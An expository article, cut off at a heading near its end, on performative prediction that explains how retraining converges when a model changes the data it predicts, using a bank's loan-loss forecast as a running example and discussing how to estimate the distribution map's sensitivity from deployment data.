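# Estimating the sensitivity of a distribution map from deployment data

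## Retraining a model on data that the model has changed

Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning theory that studies models that influence the data they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The usual theory of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples to predict an outcome from a set of features, assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as past ones, whatever model is in use. This assumption often fails for predictions about people. A platform prominently displays a video that it expects viewers to like, and the placement itself brings the video more clicks. A navigation service reports a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up.

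*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself because people act on it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still be correct. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then the curve of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not that a forecaster who keeps correcting past errors would reach it. Perdomo and colleagues studied that second question for machine learning models.

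### A lender and its applicants

A bank might fit a model to its past loans, use it to predict each new applicant's risk of default from their finances, and then decide from the score who gets credit and at what rate. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguished two ways in which this changes the data. Applicants with poor scores pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default. Applicants also learn what the score rewards and adjust their payment patterns, perhaps without becoming safer borrowers. The bank then fits its next model to records of a population that the last model helped to shape.

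The parameters θ are the numbers that determine the model's predictions. In the loan example, a data point z is an applicant's features together with the outcome of the loan. Deployment means putting a model into use, so that people or other systems can respond to it. The distribution map D assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of data that appears once θ is in use. In its basic form, the map depends only on the deployed model, so it ignores what the bank deployed before and outside causes of change such as recessions. It also describes the population after borrowers have fully responded to the model, which may take years.

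To express how strongly the data respond, one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance W is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other, as if each were a heap of earth and one had to reshape the first heap into the second. For two normal distributions with the same variance it is just the gap between their means. The sensitivity ε of the distribution map is then the smallest number for which

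W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the parameters. At ε = 0 the population ignores the model, and the classical theory applies. At ε = 0.5, a change of one unit in the parameters moves the data by half a unit on average at most.

Retraining means repeatedly fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly model θ fits data point z, and let G(θ) be the model with the smallest average loss on D(θ). Retraining then produces the sequence θₖ₊₁ = G(θₖ). A stable point is a model θ* with G(θ*) = θ*. If the bank deploys it, collects the new data and refits, it gets the same model back. A stable point is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, but it can differ from the best possible model, which has the lowest average loss when each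 candidate is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compared stable points to echo chambers, since the data that the bank then collects gives no evidence against the model, even if a better one exists.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem requires two properties of the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upward at least as steeply as a parabola with second derivative γ, in every direction and for every data point. And its gradient with respect to θ, written ∇ℓ, must be β-smooth in the data:

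‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β ‖z − z′‖.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is below γ/β, retraining converges from any starting model to a unique stable point, and that after k rounds

‖θₖ − θ*‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖.

The convergence condition is εβ/γ < 1. A change in the model shifts the data by at most ε times the size of the change. That shift changes the loss gradient by at most β times the size of the shift, and the curvature γ limits how far the minimum then moves.

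Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's short version of the proof compares the results of one round of retraining from two different models, θ and φ. Let v = G(φ) − G(θ) be the difference between these results. The aim is to show that v is shorter than θ − φ.

The curvature comes first. On the data D(θ), the minimum of the average loss lies at G(θ). Anyone who walks from there to G(φ) climbs, and strong convexity puts a floor under the slope on arrival:

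E[∇ℓ(z; G(φ))]ᵀ v ≥ γ ‖v‖², with z drawn from D(θ).

Next comes a ceiling on the same slope. On the other data, D(φ), the point G(φ) is itself the minimum, so the average gradient there is zero. (If the minimum sits on the edge of the permitted parameters, an inequality takes the place of the zero and the argument still works.) The slope in the first step must therefore come entirely from the difference between D(θ) and D(φ). A theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein limits such differences: if a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times their Wasserstein distance. Here the function is ∇ℓ(z; G(φ))ᵀ v, which changes by at most β‖v‖ per unit, so the slope is at most

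β ‖v‖ · W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ εβ ‖v‖ ‖θ − φ‖.

Floor and ceiling together give γ‖v‖² ≤ εβ‖v‖‖θ − φ‖, and division by γ‖v‖ leaves ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − φ‖.

The last step uses Banach's fixed-point theorem. If a map multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any start. Setting φ = θ* and applying the inequality k times gives the stated rate. The contraction factor is the factor by which a round of retraining actually shrinks or stretches the distance between two starting models. It is at most εβ/γ and can be smaller.

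### An example with one parameter

In an example that can be solved by hand, the bank forecasts a single number θ, the average loss on a loan, and uses it to set interest rates. Actual losses follow a normal distribution with mean 1 + aθ and variance 1. The constant 1 is the average loss when the forecast is zero, and a is how strongly the average loss responds to the forecast. A positive a means that a higher forecast causes more defaults by raising interest rates. The bank measures its error by ℓ(z; θ) = ½(z − θ)².

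The gradient of this loss is θ − z. It changes one for one with both θ and z, so γ = 1 and β = 1. Two models θ and θ′ produce normal distributions whose means lie |a| · |θ − θ′| apart, so ε = |a| and the convergence condition is |a| < 1. The best fit under squared error is the mean, so retraining gives θₖ₊₁ = 1 + aθₖ, which has a stable point at 1/(1 − a).

| Response a | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Stable point |
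|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.176 | 2.5 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.544 | 0.625 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.368 | −5 |
| −1.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.488 | 0.455 |

With a = 0.6, the distance to the stable point goes from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.9 and 0.54. It is multiplied by exactly 0.6 each round, so the bound is tight in this example. With a = 1.2, there is still a stable point at −5, but each round of retraining moves the forecast further from it, and the forecasts grow without limit. Negative values of a describe a self-defeating forecast, as on the road that fills up. They make the forecasts swing from side to side, with swings that shrink if |a| < 1 and grow if |a| > 1. At a = 1, the forecast rises by 1 every round and there is no stable point.

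### When the response is too strong

When a = 1.2, a natural remedy is to penalise large predictions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, showed that linear retraining of this kind with a penalty of strength δ converges exactly when the feedback strength is below 1 + δ in absolute value. In the bank's case the rule becomes θₖ₊₁ = (1 + aθₖ)/(1 + δ). A penalty of δ = 0.5 reduces the factor of 1.2 to 0.8, and the forecasts settle at about 3.33. That forecast is still wrong, because average losses are 5 when the bank uses it. Hardt argues that the penalised model still carries the right signal up to a scale factor, which matters most where only the ranking counts, as with videos. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, were less hopeful about penalties in general and warned that they can remove the meaningful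 equilibria.

Other ways around the threshold are also limited. Replacing full refits with small gradient steps does not remove it. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that when ε is at or above γ/β, there are cases in which gradient descent does not converge at any step size. Changing units does not help either, because doubling the scale of the parameters halves ε and β and quarters γ, which leaves εβ/γ the same. A cleverer search for the stable point is limited too. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that, for models with many parameters, finding even an approximate stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. This hardness begins just above εβ/γ = 1 if one asks for enough precision, and it persists with a quadratic loss and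 a linear response. The result concerns the worst case, and the one-parameter bank above is trivial to solve at any a other than 1, but it does show that the threshold is more than an artefact of one proof.

Some distribution maps have no finite ε, because a tiny change in the model can make the data jump. This can happen when institutions act on a cutoff, as they often do. A school might, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some value. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats a simple example in which every data point equals 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining under squared error then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists. The paper's solution is to choose at random among several models. Choosing with equal probability between a model just below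 ½ and one just above it produces ones and zeros in equal numbers. The best fit to that mixture is ½, so both models are close to optimal. The paper proves that a broad class of learning algorithms produces such stable mixtures for any distribution map, even one with no finite ε. This result does not assure the bank that its latest single model will settle, and the known guarantee of that still depends on how strongly the data respond to the model.

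### What a deployer can see

The theorem takes ε as given, so a bank that wants to rely on the guarantee has to estimate it. The bank never observes the distribution map, only samples from D(θ) for the few models θ that it has deployed. Since ε is a maximum over all pairs of models, these samples can refute the convergence condition but cannot confirm it without further assumptions. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no study that had recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Trying out many models on real people is expensive and sometimes unethical, and the record would apply only to the model architecture chosen at the start.

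Often the bank sees even less than a sample from D(θ), because it learns about repayment only from applicants it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which all applicants have the same outcome, but the model in use accepts only the tenth of them whose single feature is positive. Refitting on everybody would set the model's parameter to zero, while refitting on the accepted tenth pushes it to the largest value allowed. A careless analyst could mistake this jump for a strong response by the population, although no one in the example responds to the model.

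In causal inference, an intervention sets a quantity from outside, whereas observation records the value it happens to have. Deploying θ is an intervention, and D(θ) describes the data that result from it. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes the intervention of using a model at all from that of using one model in place of another. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues covers only the second. A performative effect is the causal effect of a deployed model, or of its predictions, on the data. For a single applicant, it is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same person under another prediction, and no one can observe both.

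A causal quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) addresses identifiability before estimation, and the bank's forecast illustrates why. Suppose the bank deploys θ = 1 and finds average losses of 1.6. This result fits both a baseline of 1 with a = 0.6 and a baseline of 1.6 with a = 0. Data on a million more loans under the same forecast would make the estimate of average losses more precise but would not help determine a. If the bank also has records from an earlier period with θ = 0 and average losses of 1, the difference gives a = 0.6, but only if nothing else changed losses between the two periods. A recession that added 0.6 would produce the same records with a = 0. Hardt proved that, in the linear model, three successive retrained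 models are enough to recover the feedback strength exactly. If their values are 0, 1 and 1.6, dividing the second change by the first gives 0.6. He also showed that this ratio no longer isolates the feedback if the baseline or the response drifts over time.

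## Which number the convergence condition needs

A bank that wants to check whether εβ/γ is below 1 must first decide what to estimate. The strength of a population's response can mean the global sensitivity in the theorem, the slope of the response near the current model, the slope in one direction of change, or the contraction factor of retraining. These numbers can differ widely, and an estimate of one may be poor evidence about another. Performative power, which measures how much a platform can steer its users, is a separate quantity that is not part of the condition.

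### Global, local and directional sensitivity

Dividing W(D(θ), D(θ′)) by ‖θ − θ′‖ gives a slope, which is how far the data move per unit of change in the model. The global ε is the steepest slope between any two permitted models, even if the bank would never use either. The local slope at θ is the steepest slope between θ and models very close to it.

If the straight line between any two permitted models contains only permitted models, ε equals the steepest local slope anywhere. When the model changes from θ to θ′ in small steps along this line, the distances the data move at each step add up to at least the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′). Comparing two widely spaced deployments can therefore understate the response between them. For example, if average losses rise as the forecast goes from 0 to 1 and fall back as it goes from 1 to 2, there may be no difference between deployments at 0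 and 2.

With more than one parameter, the slope also depends on the direction of the change. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records, each with ten features, to simulate a lender. Applicants could manipulate three features (their use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans), and they shifted each by −ε times the model's weight on it. An update that changes only the weight on age therefore moves no data, while one that changes only the three manipulable weights moves the data by the full ε per unit of change in the weights.

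Past updates give evidence only about the directions they took. Suppose a bank forecasts average losses on mortgages and on business loans. Losses respond to the forecast with a slope of 0.2 for mortgages and 1.5 for business loans. The mortgage forecast starts 1 unit from its stable value and the business forecast starts 0.001 from its own. After the first update, the next five are 0.20, 0.20, 0.21, 0.43 and 1.34 times as long as the one before. The response looks weak for the first three of these because the updates run almost entirely in the mortgage direction, even though the error in the business forecast grows by 50% each round.

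A change in one parameter can also affect a different coordinate of the data. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, gave an example with two parameters in which the first parameter shifts only the second coordinate, and the second parameter shifts only the first coordinate. A deployer who varied the first parameter and measured only the first coordinate would miss the response, however strong it was.

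The contraction factor depends on how the bank retrains as well as on the population. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao simulated a population for which plain retraining oscillated widely, and found that retraining converged to the stable point when they added a strong enough penalty for moving away from the previous model. In the one-number forecast, where average losses are 1 + aθ, a penalty of ½(θ − θₖ)² changes the factor from a to (a + 1)/2. For the self-defeating forecast with a = −1.2, the new factor is −0.1, so the oscillations die out quickly. For a = 1.2 it is 1.1, and the forecasts still diverge. The penalty leaves ε unchanged in both cases.

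### Data can refute the condition but not confirm it

Suppose the bank has deployed forecasts of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 and found average losses of 2.2 each time. The slope between every pair of deployments is zero, so the bank refits and deploys 2.2. But the bank demands collateral once the forecast passes 2, and with collateral average losses fall to 1.6. The next refit gives 1.6, the bank stops asking for collateral, losses return to 2.2, and the forecast alternates between 1.6 and 2.2 forever. The average loss jumps by 0.6 at a forecast of 2, so ε is infinite.

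The steepest slope among the deployed pairs is only a lower bound on ε. If it exceeds γ/β by more than sampling error can explain, the convergence condition is false. If it stays below γ/β, the condition may still fail, because models the bank has not deployed could give a steeper slope.

An assumption about the shape of the map can supply the missing information. If average losses respond linearly to a single forecast and nothing else about the data changes, two deployments determine ε. Assuming a limit on how quickly the slope can change also helps. If the slope is zero at 1.4 and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of θ, it is at most 0.3 at θ = 2 and cannot reach 1 before θ = 3.4. This assumption rules out the jump, but the three deployments are not evidence for it. The bank can also assume less if it permits fewer models. If it caps its forecasts at 1.9, retraining stops at 1.9, which is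 stable but too low.

Economic theory does not make smoothness a safe assumption. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), the standard model of people who adapt to a classifier produces jumps in the aggregate response, so the paper treats smoothness as a separate requirement for a better model of behaviour. Farina and Perdomo pointed to Wisconsin data in which public school students' chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra help. But a jump in each student's outcome need not make the whole distribution jump. If scores are spread smoothly, a small change to the model moves only a few students across the cutoff. The danger is greatest when many people share the same score, as they do when the bank makes one forecast for everyone.

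Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, showed how much a deployer can learn about untried models once it knows ε. After deploying θ, the bank can calculate the loss of any other model θ′ on the data from D(θ). The bank does not know how far the data would move if it deployed θ′, but ε‖θ − θ′‖ limits that distance. Their algorithm uses this limit to discard poor models without deploying anything close to them. The algorithm takes ε as an input, so it cannot provide evidence that ε is small.

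Retraining can converge even when the condition fails. With the same jump at 2, but average losses of 1.4 below it and 0.8 above it, retraining reaches 1.4 within two rounds from any start, although ε is infinite. The lender simulation by Perdomo and colleagues is a less artificial example. They set γ to about 0.054 and β to at least 2, so ε had to be below about 0.027, and only their setting of ε = 0.01 met this condition. They derived a stricter threshold for retraining by gradient steps, which none of their settings met, yet the gradient steps still converged when ε was small.

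### When only the spread changes

Changes that have no effect on retraining can also make the global ε large. Suppose that under a forecast θ, half of the loans lose the bank 1 + 10θ and the other half lose 1 − 10θ, where a negative loss is a profit. The average loss is 1 for every forecast. Raising the forecast by 0.1 moves every loss by 1, so ε = 10. With the squared error of the earlier example, β = γ = 1 and εβ/γ = 10, far above the threshold. But the best forecast under squared error is the average, so the contraction factor is zero and retraining reaches the stable point of 1 in one round from any start.

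Perdomo and colleagues gave a related example, a family of normal distributions in which one group of parameters sets the mean and another sets the spread. Their bound on ε is the larger of the two response strengths, so one cannot tell from it whether the mean or the spread is responding. Which one matters depends on what the bank predicts. If the bank instead forecast the loss that nine in ten loans do not exceed, the refit in the two-halves example would be 1 + 10θ, and the forecasts would go from 1 to 11 to 111.

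### The shift in the average gradient

In the proof by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the Wasserstein distance has only one job, which is to limit how much the average gradient of the loss can differ between two datasets. One can measure that difference directly. Let g(θ; φ) be the average of ∇ℓ(z; φ) over data from D(θ). Here θ is the model that produced the data and φ is the model at which one evaluates the gradient. Let κ be the smallest number for which

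‖g(θ; φ) − g(θ′; φ)‖ ≤ κ ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ, θ′ and φ.

*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) proves that retraining converges to a unique stable point if κ < γ, and that each round multiplies distances by at most κ/γ. Since κ is at most εβ,

contraction factor ≤ κ/γ ≤ εβ/γ.

In the example where only the spread changes, the average gradient is φ − 1 whatever the bank deploys, so κ = 0 and the bound gives the right answer. In the original forecast example, κ = |a|. For linear regression with squared error, the average gradient depends on the data only through the average products of pairs of features and of each feature with the outcome, so the refit changes only if these averages change.

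The original bound is exact for the one-number forecast, and *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no formula using only ε, β and γ can guarantee faster convergence. The bound with κ does better because κ depends on which changes in the data affect the loss. It also has a sharp limit, since *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* shows that a stable point may not exist once κ reaches γ. In the original forecast example, if the bank rules out negative forecasts, no stable point exists for any a ≥ 1.

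To estimate the shift for one pair of deployments, the bank picks a model φ, averages the loss gradient at φ over each of the two datasets, and divides the length of the difference between the averages by ‖θ − θ′‖. This is often easier than estimating a Wasserstein distance, because the bank estimates one average per parameter rather than the distance between two whole distributions. The bank also does not have to refit the model. But κ is still a maximum over all models, so three deployments below 2 would not reveal a jump at 2 in the average gradient, just as they did not reveal the jump in the data.

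Near the current model, the same idea gives a complete description of retraining. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived the derivative of the refit G(θ) with respect to the deployed model:

∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹B.

The matrix B describes how the average gradient at the refit changes when the bank slightly changes the deployed model. H is the curvature of the average loss at the refit, on the current data. In the forecast example, B = −a and H = 1, so ∇G = a. To estimate this matrix, Li and colleagues proposed deploying a slightly altered model for each parameter, alongside the current one. They suggested a company could charge slightly different prices in different local markets. This is practical for a policy with a few parameters, but a model with a million parameters would need a million extra deployments.

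The full matrix can also show that retraining converges when a single contraction factor cannot. Suppose the stable point is zero and retraining turns the parameters (θ₁, θ₂) into (0, 2θ₁). Two models that differ by 1 in θ₁ differ by 2 after one round, so the contraction factor is 2. After the second round both are at zero, so retraining has converged. In general, retraining converges from nearby starts if repeated multiplication by ∇G at the stable point shrinks every vector to zero, even if a single multiplication stretches some of them.

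### Units, curvature and smoothness

A value of ε can't be interpreted without β and γ, because all three depend on the units. The bank in the forecast example, with a = 0.6, could rewrite its forecast in dollars but leave the loan records in thousands of dollars.

| Unit of the forecast | ε | β | γ | εβ/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of dollars | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Dollars | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.6 |

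The ratio stays the same only if the bank rescales all parameters by the same factor. In the two-parameter example above, with squared error on each coordinate, measuring θ₂ in units four times as large lowers the contraction factor from 2 to 0.5 but raises εβ/γ from 2 to 8. Retraining produces the same models in either set of units.

The constants β and γ are properties of the loss, which the bank chooses, so it can sometimes calculate them without an experiment. This becomes harder even in linear regression. The squared error for one applicant does not change when θ moves in a direction that leaves that applicant's prediction the same. With two or more parameters, the loss at every data point is therefore flat in some direction, and γ in the original theorem is zero. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao used a weaker requirement, under which only the average loss on each D(θ) has to curve upward. Linear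 regression can meet this requirement, but γ now depends on the data. If applicants respond to a new model in a way that makes two features nearly proportional, γ falls towards zero. The bank therefore needs a lower limit on γ that holds under every permitted model, and a value that is too high could make the convergence condition appear to hold when it does not.

Perdomo and colleagues obtained their γ by penalizing large parameters, which guarantees some curvature. Many neural networks lack such curvature, and without it even a tiny response of the data to the model can prevent convergence. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is βyθ, the outcome y equals εθ, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The best fit is −1 on data from a positive θ and 1 on data from a negative θ, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

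The bank needs an upper limit on β. In linear regression, the gradient for one applicant is the prediction error times the features, and it changes faster when the features or parameters are large. A finite β therefore requires limits on both. In their simulation, Perdomo and colleagues calculated part of their smoothness constant from the models that retraining visited, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for other models.

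### Distance between predictions

Borrowers usually respond to the bank's predictions, or to what it does with them, and not to the model's parameters. Two neural networks can have very different parameters and make identical predictions, for example if they have the same hidden units in a different order. A small change in the parameters can change many predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measured the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their predictions. The loss then only has to curve upward as a function of the prediction, which squared error does even when the model is a neural network.

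In exchange, they needed a stricter measure of how far the data move. The χ² divergence takes the squared difference between two probability densities at each data point, divides it by one of the densities, and adds up the results. Let s be the largest ratio of this divergence to the squared distance between predictions. Mofakhami and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the set of possible prediction functions is convex and

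√(Cs) · M/γ < 1.

Here γ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the prediction, M is the largest size of the loss's gradient with respect to the prediction, and C limits how much the distance between predictions depends on whose data is used to measure it. Khorsandi and colleagues later removed C by measuring that distance on the data the deployed model produces. For neural networks, whose prediction functions do not form a convex set, Mofakhami and colleagues proved convergence to a neighbourhood of a stable model under a condition twice as strict.

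The Wasserstein distance would not work here. Mofakhami and colleagues constructed a case where the data move very little in Wasserstein distance, but the model is so steep that its predictions at the moved points change a great deal. Retraining then alternates between two models for any sensitivity above zero. The χ² divergence, however, is infinite whenever a new model leads to data that could not occur under the old one.

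Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theory on the same kind of credit data, with a small neural network. Simulated applicants whom the model rejected replaced their manipulable features with those of a randomly chosen applicant. Every applicant had at least a probability δ of rejection, and the stricter condition for neural networks became 2(1 − δ)/δ < 1. The left side is 0.86 at δ = 0.7 and 0.22 at δ = 0.9, and retraining converged in both cases. The condition fails at δ = 0.1 and 0.4, where the theory predicts neither convergence nor divergence. The test confirms the theorem but does not show that a bank could estimate s, because the researchers calculated s from a response rule they wrote themselves. They also argued that many applications call for a further step, which is to measure the distance between models' decisions. If two models give an applicant different scores but the same loan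 on the same terms, the applicant may have nothing to respond to.

The table uses distance between parameters, as in the original theorem.

| Quantity | What it would establish | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Global sensitivity ε | If εβ/γ < 1, retraining converges from any permitted start. If not, retraining may or may not converge. | Data from all permitted models, or from a few together with an assumption about the shape of the map |
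| Local slope near the current model | If the slope times β/γ is below 1 around a nearby stable point, retraining converges from close enough. | Small changes to the model in every direction, and an assumption that the response is smooth nearby |
| Slope in one direction | If it exceeds γ/β, the convergence condition is false. If it is small, other directions may still respond strongly. | Two deployments that differ in that direction |
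| Contraction factor of retraining | If it stays below some number less than 1 for all pairs of models, this way of retraining converges from any start. A value above 1 for some pair does not prove divergence. | Refits on data from different deployments, or the shift in the average gradient together with the curvature; for all pairs, also an assumption about untested models |

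## Comparing the data before and after each update

A bank that has retrained its model for several years may have kept each version's parameters and the loan data from when it was in use. If nothing else changed and borrowers had time to respond, the loans before and after an update are samples from D(θ) and D(θ′), and the bank can use them to estimate how the distribution responds without running an experiment. Even then, sampling error is often too large to tell whether retraining converges.

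### Dividing the change in the data by the size of the update

The simplest estimate divides the distance between two successive datasets by the distance between the two models. In the running example, where losses have mean 1 + aθ and variance 1, the bank can use n loans under each forecast to estimate a as

â = (average loss after the update − average loss before it) / (θ′ − θ).

Each average has a standard error of 1/√n, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). Dividing this by the size of the update gives the standard error of â. With n = 10,000, it is 0.014 for an update of 1, 0.14 for an update of 0.1 and 1.4 for an update of 0.01. With the smallest update, the estimate could easily be 2 or −0.8 when the true response is 0.6. For a standard error of 0.1, the bank needs 200 loans under each forecast if the update is 1, 20,000 if it is 0.1, and 2 million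 if it is 0.01.

Updates shrink as retraining converges. With a = 0.6 and a starting value of 0, the first update is 1, the fifth is 0.13 and the tenth is 0.01. Nearly all the information therefore comes from the first few updates.

Later updates can also bias the estimate. The bank sets each new forecast equal to the average loss under the current one. If that average is high by chance, the update is larger and the following change in losses looks smaller. Once the forecasts have settled, the updates are almost entirely chance variation. If the bank then regresses each change in average losses on the update before it, the slope is near −(1 − a)/2, which is −0.2 when the true response a is 0.6. The bank can avoid this bias by fitting the forecast on half of the loans and measuring the change on the other half.

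Large updates reduce the effect of sampling error, but they can hide how the response varies between the two models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity: From Policy Feedback to Self-Evolving Systems* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off for deployments that a company alters on purpose. If η is the size of the alteration, the paper's bound on the squared error has one term proportional to 1/(η√n) and another proportional to η.

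### Sampling error in the Wasserstein distance

For data with several features, the bank needs a distance between whole distributions, and estimating it from samples adds a bias. If the bank draws two samples under the same model, the true distance is zero, but the samples differ by chance, so the measured distance is positive. These errors don't cancel over many repetitions, as chance differences between two averages do, because a distance is never negative. For two samples of 10,000 from the normal distribution in the example, the expected Wasserstein distance is about 0.018. Dividing that by an update of 0.01 gives an apparent sensitivity of 1.8 for a population that ignores the model.

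The bias gets much worse with more dimensions because data points are sparser. A point's closest match in the other sample is then far away even if both samples come from the same distribution. In m > 2 dimensions, the distance between two such samples of n records shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/m), so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many records. Gao and colleagues noted that the original guarantee for retraining on finite samples has the same slow rate, whereas their own intervals for the fitted parameters shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). Averages of the loss gradient also have errors of order n^(−1/2), which is a practical reason to estimate the shift in the average gradient instead.

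A bank that still wants the Wasserstein distance can measure it between two samples collected under an unchanged model, which gives a baseline for the distance that chance alone produces. These samples must be as large as those from the two deployments, because smaller samples lie further apart. If the distance between deployments is no larger than the baseline, the bank has no evidence that the data moved. If it is larger, subtracting the baseline gives only a rough correction. In the one-number example, the bias nearly disappears once the true shift is much larger than the sampling error, so subtracting the baseline would understate the shift.

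Other measures avoid the distance between distributions. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines sensitivity through the difference in one model's prediction error between the two datasets, which a deployer can calculate for any kind of data. However, a shift can leave this error unchanged. For example, if average losses rise from 1 to 1.6 and the variance stays the same, a forecast of 1.3 has the same average squared error before and after. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) instead counts the people who respond to the model. A navigation company tries a new model on n drivers in San Francisco, records the number m who change their route because of it, and uses m/n as an estimate for the whole Bay Area. To find m, the company has to know which route each driver would otherwise have taken. The count also doesn't distinguish short detours from long ones.

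### Regressing each model on the one before

The bank can also use only the sequence of fitted models, without the individual loans. In the example, each new forecast equals 1 + aθₖ plus a sampling error with standard deviation 1/√n. A regression of θₖ₊₁ on θₖ therefore estimates a, which is also the contraction factor in this example, and the bank does not need to know β or γ to run it.

Suppose a = 0.9 and the forecasts have settled into small fluctuations around the stable point. After T retrainings, the standard error of the slope is about √((1 − a²)/T), or 0.1 for T = 20. An estimate of 0.9 then has a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.1, so the bank cannot rule out divergence. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 76 retrainings, or more than six years of monthly updates. More loans per month would not help, because they would reduce the fluctuations used to estimate the slope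 by the same proportion as the sampling error in each forecast.

A bank that starts far from the stable point learns faster. If its first forecast is one unit away and it has 10,000 loans per round, the same 20 retrainings give a standard error of about 0.009. This assumes the response is linear over the whole distance.

Short regressions like this also tend to underestimate a factor near 1. The bank has to use the same few forecasts to estimate the level they return to, so its estimate lies close to wherever they happened to be. The forecasts then seem to return to that level faster than they really do. By Maurice Kendall's 1954 approximation, the average error is about −(1 + 3a)/T. For a = 0.9 and T = 20 this is −0.19, so a typical estimate is close to 0.7, and retraining looks more stable than it is. At a = 1 the estimates are also skewed, and the usual confidence interval is not valid.

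With d parameters, the slope becomes a matrix with d² entries. The records do not determine this matrix until the bank has retrained more than d times.

### Errors that carry over between rounds

A chance error in one forecast changes the data for the next. Li and colleagues proved in 2025 how these errors accumulate. They compared each fitted model with the one that retraining would have reached with unlimited data, and split the difference into the sampling error of the current round and the error inherited from earlier rounds. Let Vₖ be n times the variance of this difference after k rounds. In the forecast example,

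Vₖ₊₁ = a²Vₖ + 1,

which settles at 1/(1 − a²) when |a| < 1. An analyst who treats the latest dataset as an ordinary sample uses a value of 1. The true standard error is 1.25 times as large for a = 0.6 and 2.3 times as large for a = 0.9.

Gao and colleagues extended this work by simulating a lender whose high predictions of default drive away low-risk borrowers. With a strong response and 10,000 loans per round, intervals meant to contain the correct value 95% of the time did so in 88.8% of simulations when they left out the inherited error and in 94.7% when they included it. Better statistical methods cannot remove this error. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, proved that, under regularity conditions, no method estimates the sequence of retrained models more precisely in large samples than plain refitting.

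Accounting for inherited error requires ∇G, the matrix that describes how the refit changes with the deployed model. In the simulation with a strong response, Gao and colleagues estimated ∇G with a typical error of 0.033; its true size was about 0.57. Their method is far more precise than a regression on 20 retrainings, but it needs data from slightly altered models as well as the regular ones, and a statistical model of the response flexible enough to contain the true one.

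Ordinary logs are enough when the deployer knows exactly how its model affects the data. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a router that sent questions to either a fast or a slow mode of a small language model. For each question they drew five answers and used the mode that gave the best one as the router's next training label. The router affected the data only through its choices of mode, and they knew the probability of each choice. The true size of ∇G was 0.066, and their estimates from the logs had a typical error of 0.011. A bank rarely knows so exactly how its borrowers respond.

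These methods do not test the convergence condition, εβ/γ < 1. Gao and colleagues assume that it holds and use a known bound on εβ/γ to construct a confidence region for the stable point.

### Change that the model did not cause

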